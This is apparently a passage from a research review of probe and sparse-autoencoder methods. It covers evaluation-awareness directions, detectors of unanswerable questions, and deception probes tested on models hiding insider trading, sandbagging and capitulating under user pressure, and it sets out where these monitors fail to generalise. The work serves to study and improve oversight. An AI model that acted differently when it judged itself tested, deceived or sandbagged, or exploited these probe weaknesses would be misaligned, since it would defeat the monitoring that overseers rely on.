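Ferrando and colleagues varied the entities, but researchers also choose how to word a contrast. The wording matters a great deal in research on evaluation awareness, which asks whether a language model can tell that someone is testing it. Researchers often take the mean activation on prompts that announce a test, subtract the mean on prompts that describe ordinary use (deployment), and measure how well the resulting direction separates other tests from other conversations. They then compare the scores of different models.

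Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined how much these scores depend on wording. He wrote six framings that present a task as a test and six that present it as deployment, and combined them into 36 pairs. One test framing describes a supervised trial whose transcripts go to human monitors. The deployment framings include a private chat with an ordinary person and an agent halfway through a job. The task text was byte-for-byte identical in every framing.

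The main experiment used four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Noël scored each direction on 400 prompts from an existing dataset, labelled as testing or deployment, and followed the usual practice of reporting

$$S = \max_\ell \left|\mathrm{AUROC}_\ell - \tfrac12\right|$$

where $\ell$ runs over the layers.

The direction depended much more on the pair of framings than on the tasks. Two directions from the same pair of framings but different halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, averaged over ten models from four families. A single task was enough to recover a pair's direction with a cosine of 0.99. Two directions from different pairs of framings had a cosine of 0.37, or an angle of about 68 degrees. A researcher could therefore find that a direction hardly changes on new tasks, which looks like strong evidence of reliability, even if another wording would not reproduce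 it.

Whether larger models appeared more or less aware than smaller ones also depended on the wording. Across the 36 pairs, the correlations between $S$ and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, 21 of them positive and 15 negative. The monitored-trial framing gave +0.94 when Noël contrasted it with the agent and −0.82 with the private chat. Two earlier studies had reported opposite signs for this relationship, and both values lie within this range.

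A correlation over four models is very noisy. Noël calculated that if the slopes were pure noise, there would still be a 0.83 probability of every test framing showing both signs, so the fact that they all did is weak evidence. He also split the 400 scoring prompts into halves and compared each pair's slope on one half with its slope on the other. The slopes correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after correction to the full number of prompts, so the slope depends mostly on the wording, not on which prompts were sampled.

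### Why more framings help

To say how many framings a comparison needs, Noël used generalizability theory, which Cronbach and others developed for psychological tests. It divides the variance of a score among its sources. Let $\sigma_m^2$ be the variance between models, $\sigma_{mw}^2$ the part that comes from models responding differently to different framings, $\sigma_{mi}^2$ the part from models responding differently to different blocks of items, and $\sigma_{res}^2$ the remainder. With $k$ framings and $n$ blocks, the error variance $\sigma_e^2$ and the generalizability coefficient $E\rho^2$ are

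$$\sigma_e^2 = \frac{1}{k}\left(\sigma_{mw}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{res}^2}{n}\right) + \frac{\sigma_{mi}^2}{n}, \qquad E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

A value of 1 means that repeating the measurement with other framings and items would rank the models identically. Researchers often ask for at least 0.80. Noël obtained 0.018 with a single framing, which is the usual practice.

More items can't fix this because, in the formula, only $k$ divides $\sigma_{mw}^2$, which was 13.4 times as large as $\sigma_{mi}^2$ in Noël's data. If the variance between models is set to 1, his results imply roughly 47 for $\sigma_{mw}^2$, 3.5 for $\sigma_{mi}^2$ and 30 for the remainder. A block contains 100 prompts.

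| Framings | Blocks of items | Approximate coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 400 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.41 |

Using a hundred times as many items barely changes the coefficient, while using ten times as many framings raises it almost eightfold. This is the problem of treating categories as fixed, but here the categories are framings rather than languages. Even with unlimited framings, the coefficient cannot exceed 0.54 unless the number of items also increases. The models' scores were also close, with the best and worst differing by 0.023 in $S$ when averaged over all framings, compared with 0.102 in the published results. If the true differences were as large as the published ones, about nine framings would be enough for a coefficient of 0.80.

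The 36 pairs reuse six framings on each side, so they are not independent. Treating them as independent raises the coefficient of the full design from 0.26 to 0.63. Combining one new test framing with six old deployment framings therefore adds much less evidence than six new framings would.

Choices in the code also mattered. Noël tried 12 versions of the analysis that all fitted the published description but differed in details such as which layers to include and whether to count blank tokens. When he added the choice of version to the design, it accounted for 27.5% of the variance, the largest single share. At one point, a change in the line-ending characters reversed the sign of a main result.

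For someone who wants a direction instead of a ranking of models, the remedy is to average the directions from several framings. Suppose each direction has length 1 and consists of a part that all framings share and a part of its own, and the separate parts are perpendicular to one another. If any two directions have a cosine of $c$, the average of $k$ directions has a cosine with the shared part of

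$$\sqrt{\frac{c}{c + (1-c)/k}}$$

With $c = 0.37$, this is 0.61 for one framing and 0.92 for ten. Averaging removes what is specific to each framing and keeps everything they share, including any nuisance. If every test framing mentions an observer, the average direction may track being watched. Tests that don't mention an observer would be a useful comparison category.

Noël's main design has only four models, all from one family, and he wrote the framings himself, so the size of the framing effect depends on how varied he made them. He repeated the experiment on six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2. The correlation with size again took both signs, ranging from −0.62 to nearly 1 in Qwen3 and from −0.84 to nearly 1 in OLMo-2, though it was positive for 83% of the pairs in OLMo-2. The coefficient for one framing also varied, from 0.012 in Qwen2.5 to 0.263 in OLMo-2 under one common method.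 One framing was too few in every family, but the number required differed between families.

### Directions without content

Another problem with the 400 scoring prompts is that the testing prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions, while the deployment prompts are requests from real users. Noël trained a classifier that saw only which words each prompt contained, and it separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. Words like "choice" indicated a test, and "write" and "message" indicated a user request. The classifier was trained on these labels and the directions were not, so comparing their scores directly isn't fair. But the result shows that a direction could score well by tracking the format of the prompts.

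Noël then measured what a direction with no relevant content would score. He took 204 pairs of activations from one of the earlier studies, where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two sides of pair $i$, and computed

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(a_i - b_i)$$

with each $s_i$ set to $+1$ or $-1$ at random. The random signs destroy the link with evaluation and leave the rest of the procedure unchanged. These directions reached between 70% and 116% of that study's published scores for the four Qwen2.5 models.

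The published score for the smallest model was 0.211. The content-free average was 0.148 when the instructions were in the system message, which sets up a conversation, and 0.206 when they were in the user's message. The earlier study's code contains both versions, with no indication of which one produced the results. For the largest model, the published score of 0.190 was below the content-free average in both versions. No model exceeded that average by two standard deviations in both versions. Noël stresses that this finding is about the measurement and does not prove that the models have no sense of being tested.

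Content-free directions score so high for two reasons. First, taking the absolute value counts an AUROC of 0.4 as a success, and taking the maximum over dozens of layers favours scores that are high by chance. Second, the two groups of prompts differ along very many directions, so a random direction picks up some of the difference.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) report a very different baseline in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts, where both prompts in a pair set the same task but one mentions a real user and the other an evaluator. They tested the direction in six models on 100 prompts from MASK, a test of honesty, and 100 conversations with real users. Its AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of every model, while random directions stayed close to 0.5.

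The two baselines measure different things. Heidari and colleagues averaged the AUROC of ten random directions at each layer without taking absolute values. A random direction is as likely to rank the tests above the conversations as below them, so its expected AUROC is 0.5 on any data. The spread around 0.5 is more informative, and it was narrow. But they reported the real direction's AUROC at its best layer, and a matching control would also use the best layer for each random direction. Their tests also differ from the conversations in topic, style and length. They argue that the matched pairs make it unlikely that the direction tracks these surface features, but Noël's framings were matched too, and the directions derived from them still varied with the wording.

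Keeping the sign of the AUROC revealed a reversal that Noël's statistic would have hidden. In one model, Nemotron 49B, the direction separated MASK from the real conversations with an AUROC of about 0.3 from the middle layers onward, when averaged over all the tokens of a prompt. An absolute value would have counted this as 0.7. Heidari and colleagues had set the decision threshold on two other benchmarks, one of school mathematics and one of common misconceptions, and accuracy on MASK fell below chance. Those two benchmarks and MASK lay on opposite sides of the real conversations, so a detector that worked on the first two would flag ordinary users as evaluators more often than it flagged MASK.

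## Two cases: detectors of unanswerable questions and of deception

Features meant to detect unanswerable questions and features meant to detect deception by the model have been tested unusually widely, partly because developers would like to use them. The first kind is supposed to respond when the available information doesn't answer a question, so that the model can decline or ask for more. Unanswerable questions and deception each include many different cases, and researchers usually select the feature using only one of them.

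### From reading tests to equations and celebrities

SQuAD 2.0, a standard reading test, pairs short passages with questions, some of which the passage doesn't answer. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, used 2,000 of its examples, half of them unanswerable, to select SAE latents in Gemma 2. They read each latent at the last token of the prompt, before JumpReLU sets small values to zero, and fitted a slope and an intercept to turn its value into a prediction. They also trained ordinary linear probes on the same examples. On other SQuAD questions, the best latents at layer 31 were about 80% accurate and the probes about 90%, compared with 50% for guessing.

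They then applied the same latents and probes to four other datasets.

| Dataset | Examples | An unanswerable case | Latents selected on SQuAD, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDK | 484 | "Where was the arrest?", after a passage that doesn't give the place | A few do well and match the probe |
| BoolQ | 2,000 | A yes/no question with the passage from a similar example | Poor |
| Equations | 2,000 | $n \times t$, when the prompt gives $n$ and $u$ but not $t$ | Several do well, as does the probe |
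| Celebrities | 600 | The age of a person with a randomly generated name | A few do well, but the probe does badly |

The layer mattered too. At layer 20, accuracy on equations was considerably worse, and only one of the top latents beat chance on celebrities.

The SAE did contain better latents, but selection on SQuAD had not found them. When Heindrich and colleagues selected on each dataset separately, the best latent exceeded 80% every time. This doesn't show that any single latent works on all five datasets, since a different latent may work on each.

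Combining up to five latents raised accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets the combinations did no better than the best single latent. Five rewordings of the SQuAD prompt made little difference, so the failures probably come more from the kind of question than from the prompt's wording. Ten probes trained on different random samples of SQuAD had very similar directions, yet their accuracy on the other datasets varied widely.

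Some of the successes may have other explanations. A latent for famous names would separate Gerard Butler from an invented "Tania Scott" without responding to missing information. On the equations, a latent could succeed just by responding to a letter that has not appeared before.

### A shifted threshold

Accuracy depends on the cut-off as well as the feature. Suppose a latent averages 0 on answerable SQuAD questions and 2 on unanswerable ones, with little spread, so the cut-off is 1. If both averages are 3 higher on mathematics problems, the latent labels every problem unanswerable. Its accuracy falls to 50%, but its AUROC stays the same.

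*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) reports failures of this kind. On unseen datasets, a trained classifier's performance fell by 30.2% on average, and a single direction's by 7.4%. The classifier generalised better only on MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that combine several facts. Adjusting the threshold improved the direction's results further, and the paper attributes the apparent failures to the threshold, not to the signal. Heindrich and colleagues kept the slope and intercept from SQuAD, so a shifted threshold may also explain some of their failures. Reporting the AUROC for each dataset would show how many. A poor threshold is still a problem for anyone using the detector, because setting a new one usually takes examples of the new kind of question.

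### Three reasons why a question has no answer

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) grouped unanswerable questions by what is missing. In two mathematics datasets, SUM and UMWP, the problem lacks information needed to solve it. In SQuAD and MuSiQue, the passage doesn't contain the answer. In SelfAware and KUQ, nobody knows the answer, as with "Did we invent math or discover it?" For each of six models, the researchers trained a linear probe on each dataset and tested it on the others without refitting.

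| Training and test data | AUROC across the six models |
|---|---|
| Same dataset, held-out questions (average) | 0.94–0.98 |
| One mathematics dataset and the other | 0.77–0.97 |
| SQuAD and MuSiQue | 0.77–0.90 |
| Mathematics and SQuAD, layer chosen on four datasets | 0.66–0.94 |
| Mathematics and SQuAD, layer chosen on all six | 0.38–0.94 |
| SelfAware to SUM | 0.46–0.57 |

Probes generalised well between datasets whose questions were missing the same thing. How well they generalised between mathematics and passages depended on the layer. Kamiński and colleagues chose the layer with the best average score within datasets. Adding two datasets to that average changed the chosen layer in three models, and the lowest AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.38.

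The SelfAware result suggests that models represent "nobody knows" separately from "this problem is incomplete". But a classifier given only which words a question contains separates SelfAware's answerable questions from its unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.94. The compilers took the answerable questions from trivia collections and wrote the unanswerable ones separately, so the label coincides with the source. KUQ has the same flaw, and a word classifier trained on either dataset scores 0.89–0.91 on the other. Good transfer between SelfAware and KUQ would therefore be weak evidence that a probe tracks whether anybody knows the answer.

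To remove this nuisance, Kamiński and colleagues subtracted the part of each activation that was predictable from the words. Probes could still separate the two halves of SelfAware, with an AUROC of 0.81–0.92. When probes trained on SelfAware were tested on SUM, the AUROC rose from 0.51–0.55 to 0.77–0.80 in three models. In the other three it rose less, from 0.46–0.57 to 0.53–0.63. So in half of the models, much of the original failure came from what the probe had learned about words. Kamiński and colleagues make no claim about whether the different kinds of unanswerability have separate representations.

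They also changed the format from single questions to 423 conversations in which the user reveals one requirement of a task at a time, and the probe has to detect when the model has enough information. In three of the four models, probes trained on single questions had an AUROC of only 0.20 to 0.55 at the middle and late layers, where they had worked best. Probes trained on the conversations reached about 0.93, but a classifier given only the user's words did equally well.

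### An instruction to deceive

Many deception probes are trained on a contrast between two instructions. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research introduced the version that later studies build on. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The system message is either "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" or the same sentence with "deceptive" in place of "honest". The researchers insert the same factual statement after each message, as if the model had written it. They then train a logistic regression to predict which message came before the statement from the model's activations on it. The training data leave out the last five tokens of each statement, so for a statement about blue whales they may include only "The blue whale is the", without the words that make it true or false.

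The statement is identical on both sides of the contrast, so its vocabulary can't explain the separation. But the messages differ, and activations carry information from earlier tokens. The probe could be responding to an intention to deceive, to playing a part, or just to the word "deceptive" earlier in the prompt.

These probes had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests where a model hides insider trading or deliberately underperforms on an evaluation (sandbagging). They also flagged some honest replies, and later work found that they often flag fiction and role-play.

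Natarajan and colleagues tested how much the choice of instructions matters. They wrote 16 pairs of instructions aimed at particular types of deception, such as white lies and concealment, 7 control pairs about other behaviour, such as joking, and 34 pairs that expressed honesty and dishonesty in other ways. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, layer, factual statements and choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer for 2.7% and the factual statements for 2.5%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

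Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement. The variance alone doesn't show this, because a new instruction changes the wording as well as the intent, and Noël found that a change in wording can be enough to change a direction. The percentages also depend on how varied the instructions and training texts were. The instructions ranged from white lies to forgery, while every set of training texts consisted of short factual claims.

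### One probe for all lies, or one for each

They then tested the probes on ten datasets of the model's own replies.

| Instructions used for training | Mean AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's standard pair | 0.689 | |
| The best single pair for all ten datasets | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| The best type of deception for each dataset | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The comparison favours the last row. Natarajan and colleagues chose the single pair on examples they never used for evaluation, but they chose each matched probe on the same data they used to score it. One dataset has only 54 examples. If 16 probes all had a true AUROC of 0.70 on that dataset and their errors were independent, the best would score about 0.83 by luck. The real probes overlap considerably, so the inflation is probably smaller.

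To check this, they picked the best probe on half of each dataset and ranked all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance, so some of the advantage is real. But a ranking doesn't show how much of the 0.108 would remain on new data.

Natarajan and colleagues also had a model write replies for each of the 16 types. The matched probe beat the standard one on 12 types and ranked in the top three on 8, whereas random ranking would put it in the top three on 3. Many of the probes scored highly on evasion, forgery and hoaxes, which they see as a sign that part of the signal is common to all types.

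The largest gain was on questions from MASK in which pressure leads the model to misstate facts it knows. The standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374, below chance, and one trained on giving convenient but inaccurate answers reached 0.697. In one example, the standard probe flags an honest answer in which the model, playing a Boeing spokesperson, admits that the company knew about a software problem. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond when a reply departs from what the role calls for. It may also respond to playing a role at all.

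### Reading a transfer matrix

A transfer matrix shows how a feature chosen on each dataset performs on all the others. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) gives one for probes in Gemma 3. The first dataset contains factual questions, with a system message that asks for either honest or false answers. The second contains conversations in which the model plays a character, and the third contains answers from MASK that contradict the model's beliefs. Each cell gives the AUROC for the 4-billion-parameter model, then for the 27-billion-parameter model.

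| Trained on | Tested on instructed answers | Tested on role-play | Tested on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed answers | 0.998 / 1.000 | 0.512 / 0.460 | 0.215 / 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.874 / 0.774 | 0.982 / 1.000 | 0.854 / 0.222 |
| MASK | 0.327 / 0.402 | 0.488 / 0.502 | 1.000 / 1.000 |

On the diagonal, the training and test texts share their format and source, so a high value rules out little except chance. It does show that a probe can detect a difference between the honest and deceptive texts in each test set. The low values off the diagonal therefore can't be due to the two kinds of text producing the same activations.

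It helps to compare each result with the one obtained by swapping the training and test datasets. In the smaller model, the probe trained on role-play works on instructed answers (0.874), but the probe trained on instructed answers fails on role-play (0.512). Some direction therefore separates both datasets, but training on instructed answers didn't produce it.

A score with an AUROC of 0.147 still carries information. It puts 85% of pairs in the wrong order, so some cue goes with deception in one dataset and with honesty in the other.

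Kumar also asked whether the probes failed because they used the wrong layer. In the 27-billion-parameter model, retraining them at the best layer for the test set lowered the average off-diagonal AUROC from 0.602 to 0.574, so the layer seems not to be the cause. But the off-diagonal cells of the published matrix average only 0.418, and until someone explains this difference, the check is weak evidence.

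A matrix can also look perfect because its datasets are too similar. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) trained probes for Qwen2.5 1.5B on honest and false answers about geography, science or history, with 12 facts per subject. All six off-diagonal AUROCs were 1.000. But every lie followed the same role-play template and every honest answer followed a short, direct question, so Nyoma concedes that the probe may have learned the template. In a further test, one set of lies came from the role-play and the other from a bluffing game. The mean AUROC fell to 0.873 on the model the probe had learned from and 0.821 on a model from another family. Nyoma reasonably concludes that the template isn't the whole explanation, but both formats still tell the model to mislead someone.

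*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) changes more between training and testing. Yoo and Skapars trained a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on role-play scenarios that give the model a chance to lie. The probe's AUROC was 0.706 when a model acting as a trader had to report whether it had used inside information, and 0.606 on sandbagging.

| Training data | Test data | What they share besides the target | AUROC |
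|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play lies about geography | Role-play lies about science | Template and instruction to lie | 1.000 |
| Role-play lies | Lies in a bluffing game | An instruction to mislead | 0.873 |
| Role-play scenarios | A trader's report | Little | 0.706 |
| Any lies | Fiction, jokes, honest mistakes | No target in the test data | Report the false-alarm rate |

These matrices don't measure false alarms on harmless text. Each AUROC compares lies with honest replies from the same dataset, so it would stay the same even if fiction scored higher than every lie. To test this, the researcher has to add columns without lies and report how often the probe fires at a fixed threshold. If it fires on 95% of lies, 30% of fiction and 1% of everything else, then 10,000 replies with 10 lies and 1,000 pieces of fiction would produce about 400 alarms, only 9 or 10 of them for lies.

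### Pirates and robots

Kumar then kept the instruction to lie but had the model write like a pirate, a robot, a poet or one of five other characters. The probes were trained only on answers in the model's ordinary style. Their mean AUROC over the eight styles was 0.759 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 in the 27-billion-parameter model. Kumar attributes the difference to larger models following the style instructions more closely.

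The larger model's new probe, trained with added examples in four of the styles, had an AUROC of 0.983 on the other four. Kumar concludes that the collapse came from narrow training data, but most of the improvement came with a change of layer, from 27 to 34. A probe trained without the extra styles scored 0.485 on the same four test styles at layer 27 and 0.921 at layer 34, so the extra styles added only 0.062.

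### What counts as a lie in the data

An instruction to lie is a proxy for lying, and models don't always obey it. In Kumar's first dataset, the model gave the correct answer in 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive. The probe separated these from the honest examples as well as it did the real lies, with AUROCs of 0.998 or higher in both models. Kumar infers that the probe detects the deceptive instruction, whether or not the model deceives.

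The table gives the predictions of three explanations for categories that could separate them.

| Category | Lying | An instruction to deceive | A false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer after an instruction to lie | fires | fires | fires |
| Correct answer after an instruction to lie | silent | fires | silent |
| False claim by a character in a story | silent | on some | fires |
| Honest mistake | silent | silent | fires |
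| Lie that serves a goal, without an instruction to lie | fires | silent | fires |

Kumar's result fits the middle explanation in the second row. The last row covers strategic deception, which matters most for monitoring and is the hardest to collect examples of. Kumar notes that existing benchmarks mostly use system messages to make models lie, and abandoned a planned sandbagging dataset because the models rarely complied.

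Honest mistakes are easier to find. Nyoma compared them with instructed lies using a score that measures how widely a model's activations spread over different directions. In Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, every lie scored above every mistake. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, mistakes also scored above honest correct answers, so the score partly tracked uncertainty. The prompts for lies were also longer, and length raises the score, but the gap between lies and honest answers remained when Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length.

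Labelling the replies avoids assuming that the model obeyed. Yoo and Skapars used labels from GPT-4o, which rated each reply honest, ambiguous or deceptive. They dropped the ambiguous replies, which made up 38% of all replies and 46% of the trader's reports. The AUROCs therefore apply only to the clear cases, but a detector in use would also have to score the ambiguous ones.

### A poor feature, or several properties

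A deception probe may fail to transfer because it learned the format of its training data instead of a property that lies share inside the model. It may also fail because there is no such shared property. Bluffing in a game, hiding a trade and failing a test on purpose all create a false belief, but a model may produce them in unrelated ways.

Yoo and Skapars offer the best evidence for the first view. They used principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, and kept the top 100 directions for the role-play data. Probes trained on the test datasets within these directions reached 0.936 on the trader's report and 0.869 on sandbagging, so the directions contained the relevant information. They then searched for a small set of directions, usually 8 to 15, on which a probe trained only on role-play would transfer well. That probe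 reached about 0.93 on the trader's report and 0.83 on sandbagging.

The search used labels from the test dataset, so it shows what is possible rather than what a researcher could achieve on unseen lies. In a version without those labels, a language model read the examples at both ends of each direction and judged whether the contrast would carry over to other kinds of deception. The 19 directions it rated highest raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on the trader's report but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

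The selected directions also give some support to the second view. The search chose different sets for the three test datasets, and only five directions appeared in more than one set, compared with about four expected for random sets of the same sizes. The sets for the two insider-trading datasets had no directions in common. This is weak evidence, though, because several different sets might work equally well.

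A simple calculation shows why one failed transfer can't decide the matter. Suppose that lies of type $i$ shift the activations by $s + p_i$, where $s$ is common to all types, $p_i$ belongs to one type, and all these vectors are perpendicular. Let $a$ be the squared length of $s$, and $b$ that of each $p_i$. Averaging the shifts for $k$ types gives a direction, and projecting on it (after scaling it to length 1) separates a new type of lie from honest text by

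$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{a + b/k}}$$

With $a = 0.1$, $b = 0.9$ and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 in every direction, a probe trained on one type has an AUROC of almost 1 on that type and 0.76 on a new one. With nine training types, the AUROC on a new type rises to 0.94. If the types have nothing in common, $a$ is zero and the AUROC on a new type stays at 0.5 however many types the probe is trained on.

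Success on the training types would not distinguish the two cases, because the averaged direction contains a piece of every $p_i$. The researcher has to leave out a whole type, train on the rest, and see whether the result on the omitted type improves as the number of training types grows. The small gain Natarajan and colleagues found with a universal probe doesn't distinguish the cases either, because they trained that probe on only one pair of instructions.

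## Deciding what the feature may be called

A deception probe that works on role-play but fails on sandbagging still detects something, and its publisher has to decide what to call it. After testing a feature, a researcher can keep the original name, broaden it, narrow it, describe several separate responses, or withdraw the claim.

| Decision | Pattern of results | A latent first called "French" |
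|---|---|---|
| Keep the name | High rates on every kind of target, low rates on its siblings | Fires on French novels and text messages, but not on Italian or Catalan |
| Broaden it | High rates on the target and its siblings, low rates on everything more distant | Fires on French, Spanish and Italian, but not on German |
| Narrow it | High rates on some kinds of target, low rates on other kinds and on siblings | Fires on French encyclopedias and laws, but not on French text messages |
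| Describe several responses | High rates on unrelated categories, low rates on everything between them | Fires on French and on chess notation |
| Withdraw the claim | The separation disappears under controls, or no name predicts the rates on new categories | Fires on one French collection and on no other |

Precision and firing rate together often show whether a feature's name should be broader or narrower. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched SAE latents with the tags that users give posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They expect a latent that scores high on one measure and low on the other to track a subcategory or supercategory of the tag, or something close to it in meaning. The French latent fits this pattern, with a high firing rate and low precision for "French", which was too narrow, and the reverse for "not English", which was too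 broad.

Incomplete labels can produce the same pattern. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that someone may mention Europe in a post and tag it only "PhD". A latent for Europe would correctly fire on that post, but scoring against the tags would make this an error. The researcher should read some of the apparent errors before broadening a name because of low precision.

### The verdict on the French latent

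Suppose the researcher decided before running the panel to accept a name if the latent fires on at least 70% of the sentences in every category the name covers, and on at most 10% in every category it excludes. Most Polish sentences contain accented letters, so the name "accented letters" counts as covering Polish.

| Name | Lowest rate in a covered category | Highest rate in an excluded category | Verdict |
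|---|---|---|---|
| French | 90% (French without accents) | 84% (Italian) | Fails |
| Accented letters | 3% (Polish) | 90% (French without accents) | Fails |
| Foreign language | 3% (Polish) | 2% (English about France) | Fails |
| Romance-language text | 75% (Romanian) | 4% (German) | Stands |

The label therefore changes from "French" to "Romance-language text". Romanian fits this label least well. Judging by the edited Spanish sentences, this may be because the latent depends mainly on short grammatical words such as "la", whereas Romanian usually attaches "the" to the end of the noun ("carte" is "book", "cartea" is "the book").

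Testing the latent on Portuguese could show that the new name is wrong. Portuguese is closely related to Spanish, but its articles are "o", "a", "um" and "uma", so "La profesora compró un libro" becomes "A professora comprou um livro". If the latent fired on only 20% of Portuguese sentences, "Romance-language text" would be too broad, and the researcher would have to narrow it to something like "text with the articles that French, Spanish and Italian share". Esperanto is an invented language whose word for "the" is "la", so a high firing rate on Esperanto text would also favour the narrower description.

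Changing one rate in the panel can change the name. If the latent fired on 40% of Romanian text instead of 75%, the best-supported name would be "French, Spanish or Italian text", which is still broader than the original name.

A labelling error can do the same. Stray French pages raised the German rate to 12.8%, above the 10% limit, so "Romance-language text" would have failed if the researcher had not corrected for them.

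The result also depends on the cut-offs. Romanian would have failed if the minimum had been 80% instead of 70%. The researcher should therefore set the cut-offs in advance and still publish every rate, because someone with a different use for the latent may need different cut-offs.

### Responding to text and changing the output

The label "Romance-language text" describes what makes the latent fire, not what the rest of the network does with it. The latent might make Spanish words more likely, help with translation or have no noticeable effect.

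Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two roles separately. For each latent, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction would promote most if it fed straight into the model's output. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they boosted the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much this raised the probability and rank of the highest-ranked token from the list.

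Among 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores tended to be high in the first half of the layers and output scores in the last third. One early latent, which fired on the word "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Boosting it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A later latent had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and boosting it moderately produced fluent sentences about a girl's hair.

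The second latent has an input score of 0, but it may still respond to something specific, such as words that usually come before "hair". The score would not capture this because it measures only matching tokens. But "hair" describes the latent's effect, so someone who used the latent to find texts about hair might get poor results.

A latent's effect can also match what it responds to. Jørgensen and Hansen chose latents for the tags they matched, and these latents steered Gemma 2 9B much better than earlier tests of SAEs had suggested. Adding the output score as a filter improved the results only modestly. What a latent responds to can therefore be a useful guide to its effect, but the effect still needs to be tested separately.

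### Testing a name in a neutrino model

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) sets out this order of work clearly. It examines PolarBERT, a model trained on simulated data from IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice that records pulses of light from the particles that neutrinos produce. PolarBERT summarises each event in 256 numbers, and a small network called the direction head uses them to estimate where the neutrino came from. An SAE converts this summary into 1,024 latents.

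Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues divided a million events into separate sets for training the SAE, checking its reconstructions, finding latents, validating them and intervening on them. They fixed the rules for each stage before evaluating it.

| Stage | Test | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Rank the latents by how well they separate two classes of event | AUROC of at least 0.75 |
| Selectivity | Repeat the test on new events, and on events matched for nuisances | The separation survives every matching that the data allow |
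| Causal relevance | Set the latent to zero and measure the change in the output | A minimum effect, at least two standard deviations from the average effect of 20 control latents |

The nuisances were the number of pulses, the total charge (a measure of brightness), the number of fully recorded pulses, and the two angles of the neutrino's true direction. The control latents fired at rates similar to the tested latent's. Without these controls, a change in the output might only show that removing any latent does some damage.

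The strongest latent separated "clean" events, which contain few partly recorded pulses, from events dominated by such pulses. Its AUROC was 0.91 on new events and 0.79 after matching. The latent also separated bright from dim events within the clean class, with an AUROC of 0.82, so Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues narrowed its name from "clean" to "bright-clean".

Another candidate was rejected because its AUROC was 0.51 after matching. Its strongest examples alone would have looked convincing, since clean events were 15 times as common among its top 1% of activations as among all events.

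When Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues removed the bright-clean latent, the direction head's average error grew by 0.03 degrees, about as much as when they removed a control latent. Replacing the whole summary with its average moved the predicted direction by 56 degrees. They then trained a second head on the same summary to predict the size of the direction error. Removing the same latent raised the predicted error by roughly a third. The latent responded to the same events in both tests, so its name did not need to change, but its effect depended on which head used the summary.

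Removing a different latent increased the direction error on bright, clean events by 15 degrees, which shows that the latent matters but not what it responds to. Its average activation rose with brightness, but it separated bright from dim events with an AUROC of only 0.53. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues call it a support latent and do not claim that it detects brightness.

### A direction for giving in

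Language models sometimes abandon a correct answer when a user objects to it. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction that tracks this behaviour in eight models from two families, Qwen and Llama. Each model answered trivia questions from a pool of 568. The user then objected by simply doubting the answer, citing an expert, expressing distress, or appealing to what other people think.

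Aamir and Bin Adil took each question on which a model sometimes switched to a wrong answer and sometimes kept its original answer, and computed the difference between the mean activations in the two cases. They averaged these differences into one direction and tested it on questions left out of the average. They required the direction to reach an AUROC of at least 0.70, a threshold they set before collecting data, and to beat a baseline with shuffled labels. No model below 7 billion parameters met both conditions.

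They then removed the direction from every layer in three models and counted how often the models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

| Model | AUROC of the direction | Change in wrong switches, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama 8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

In Qwen 7B, the rate fell from 17.8% to 13.0%, a relative drop of about 27%. Removing the other two directions had no detectable effect. The weakest direction had beaten its shuffled baseline, so a researcher looking only at statistical significance might have reported it as a discovery. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that how far a direction exceeds the 0.70 threshold predicts whether removing it will change behaviour.

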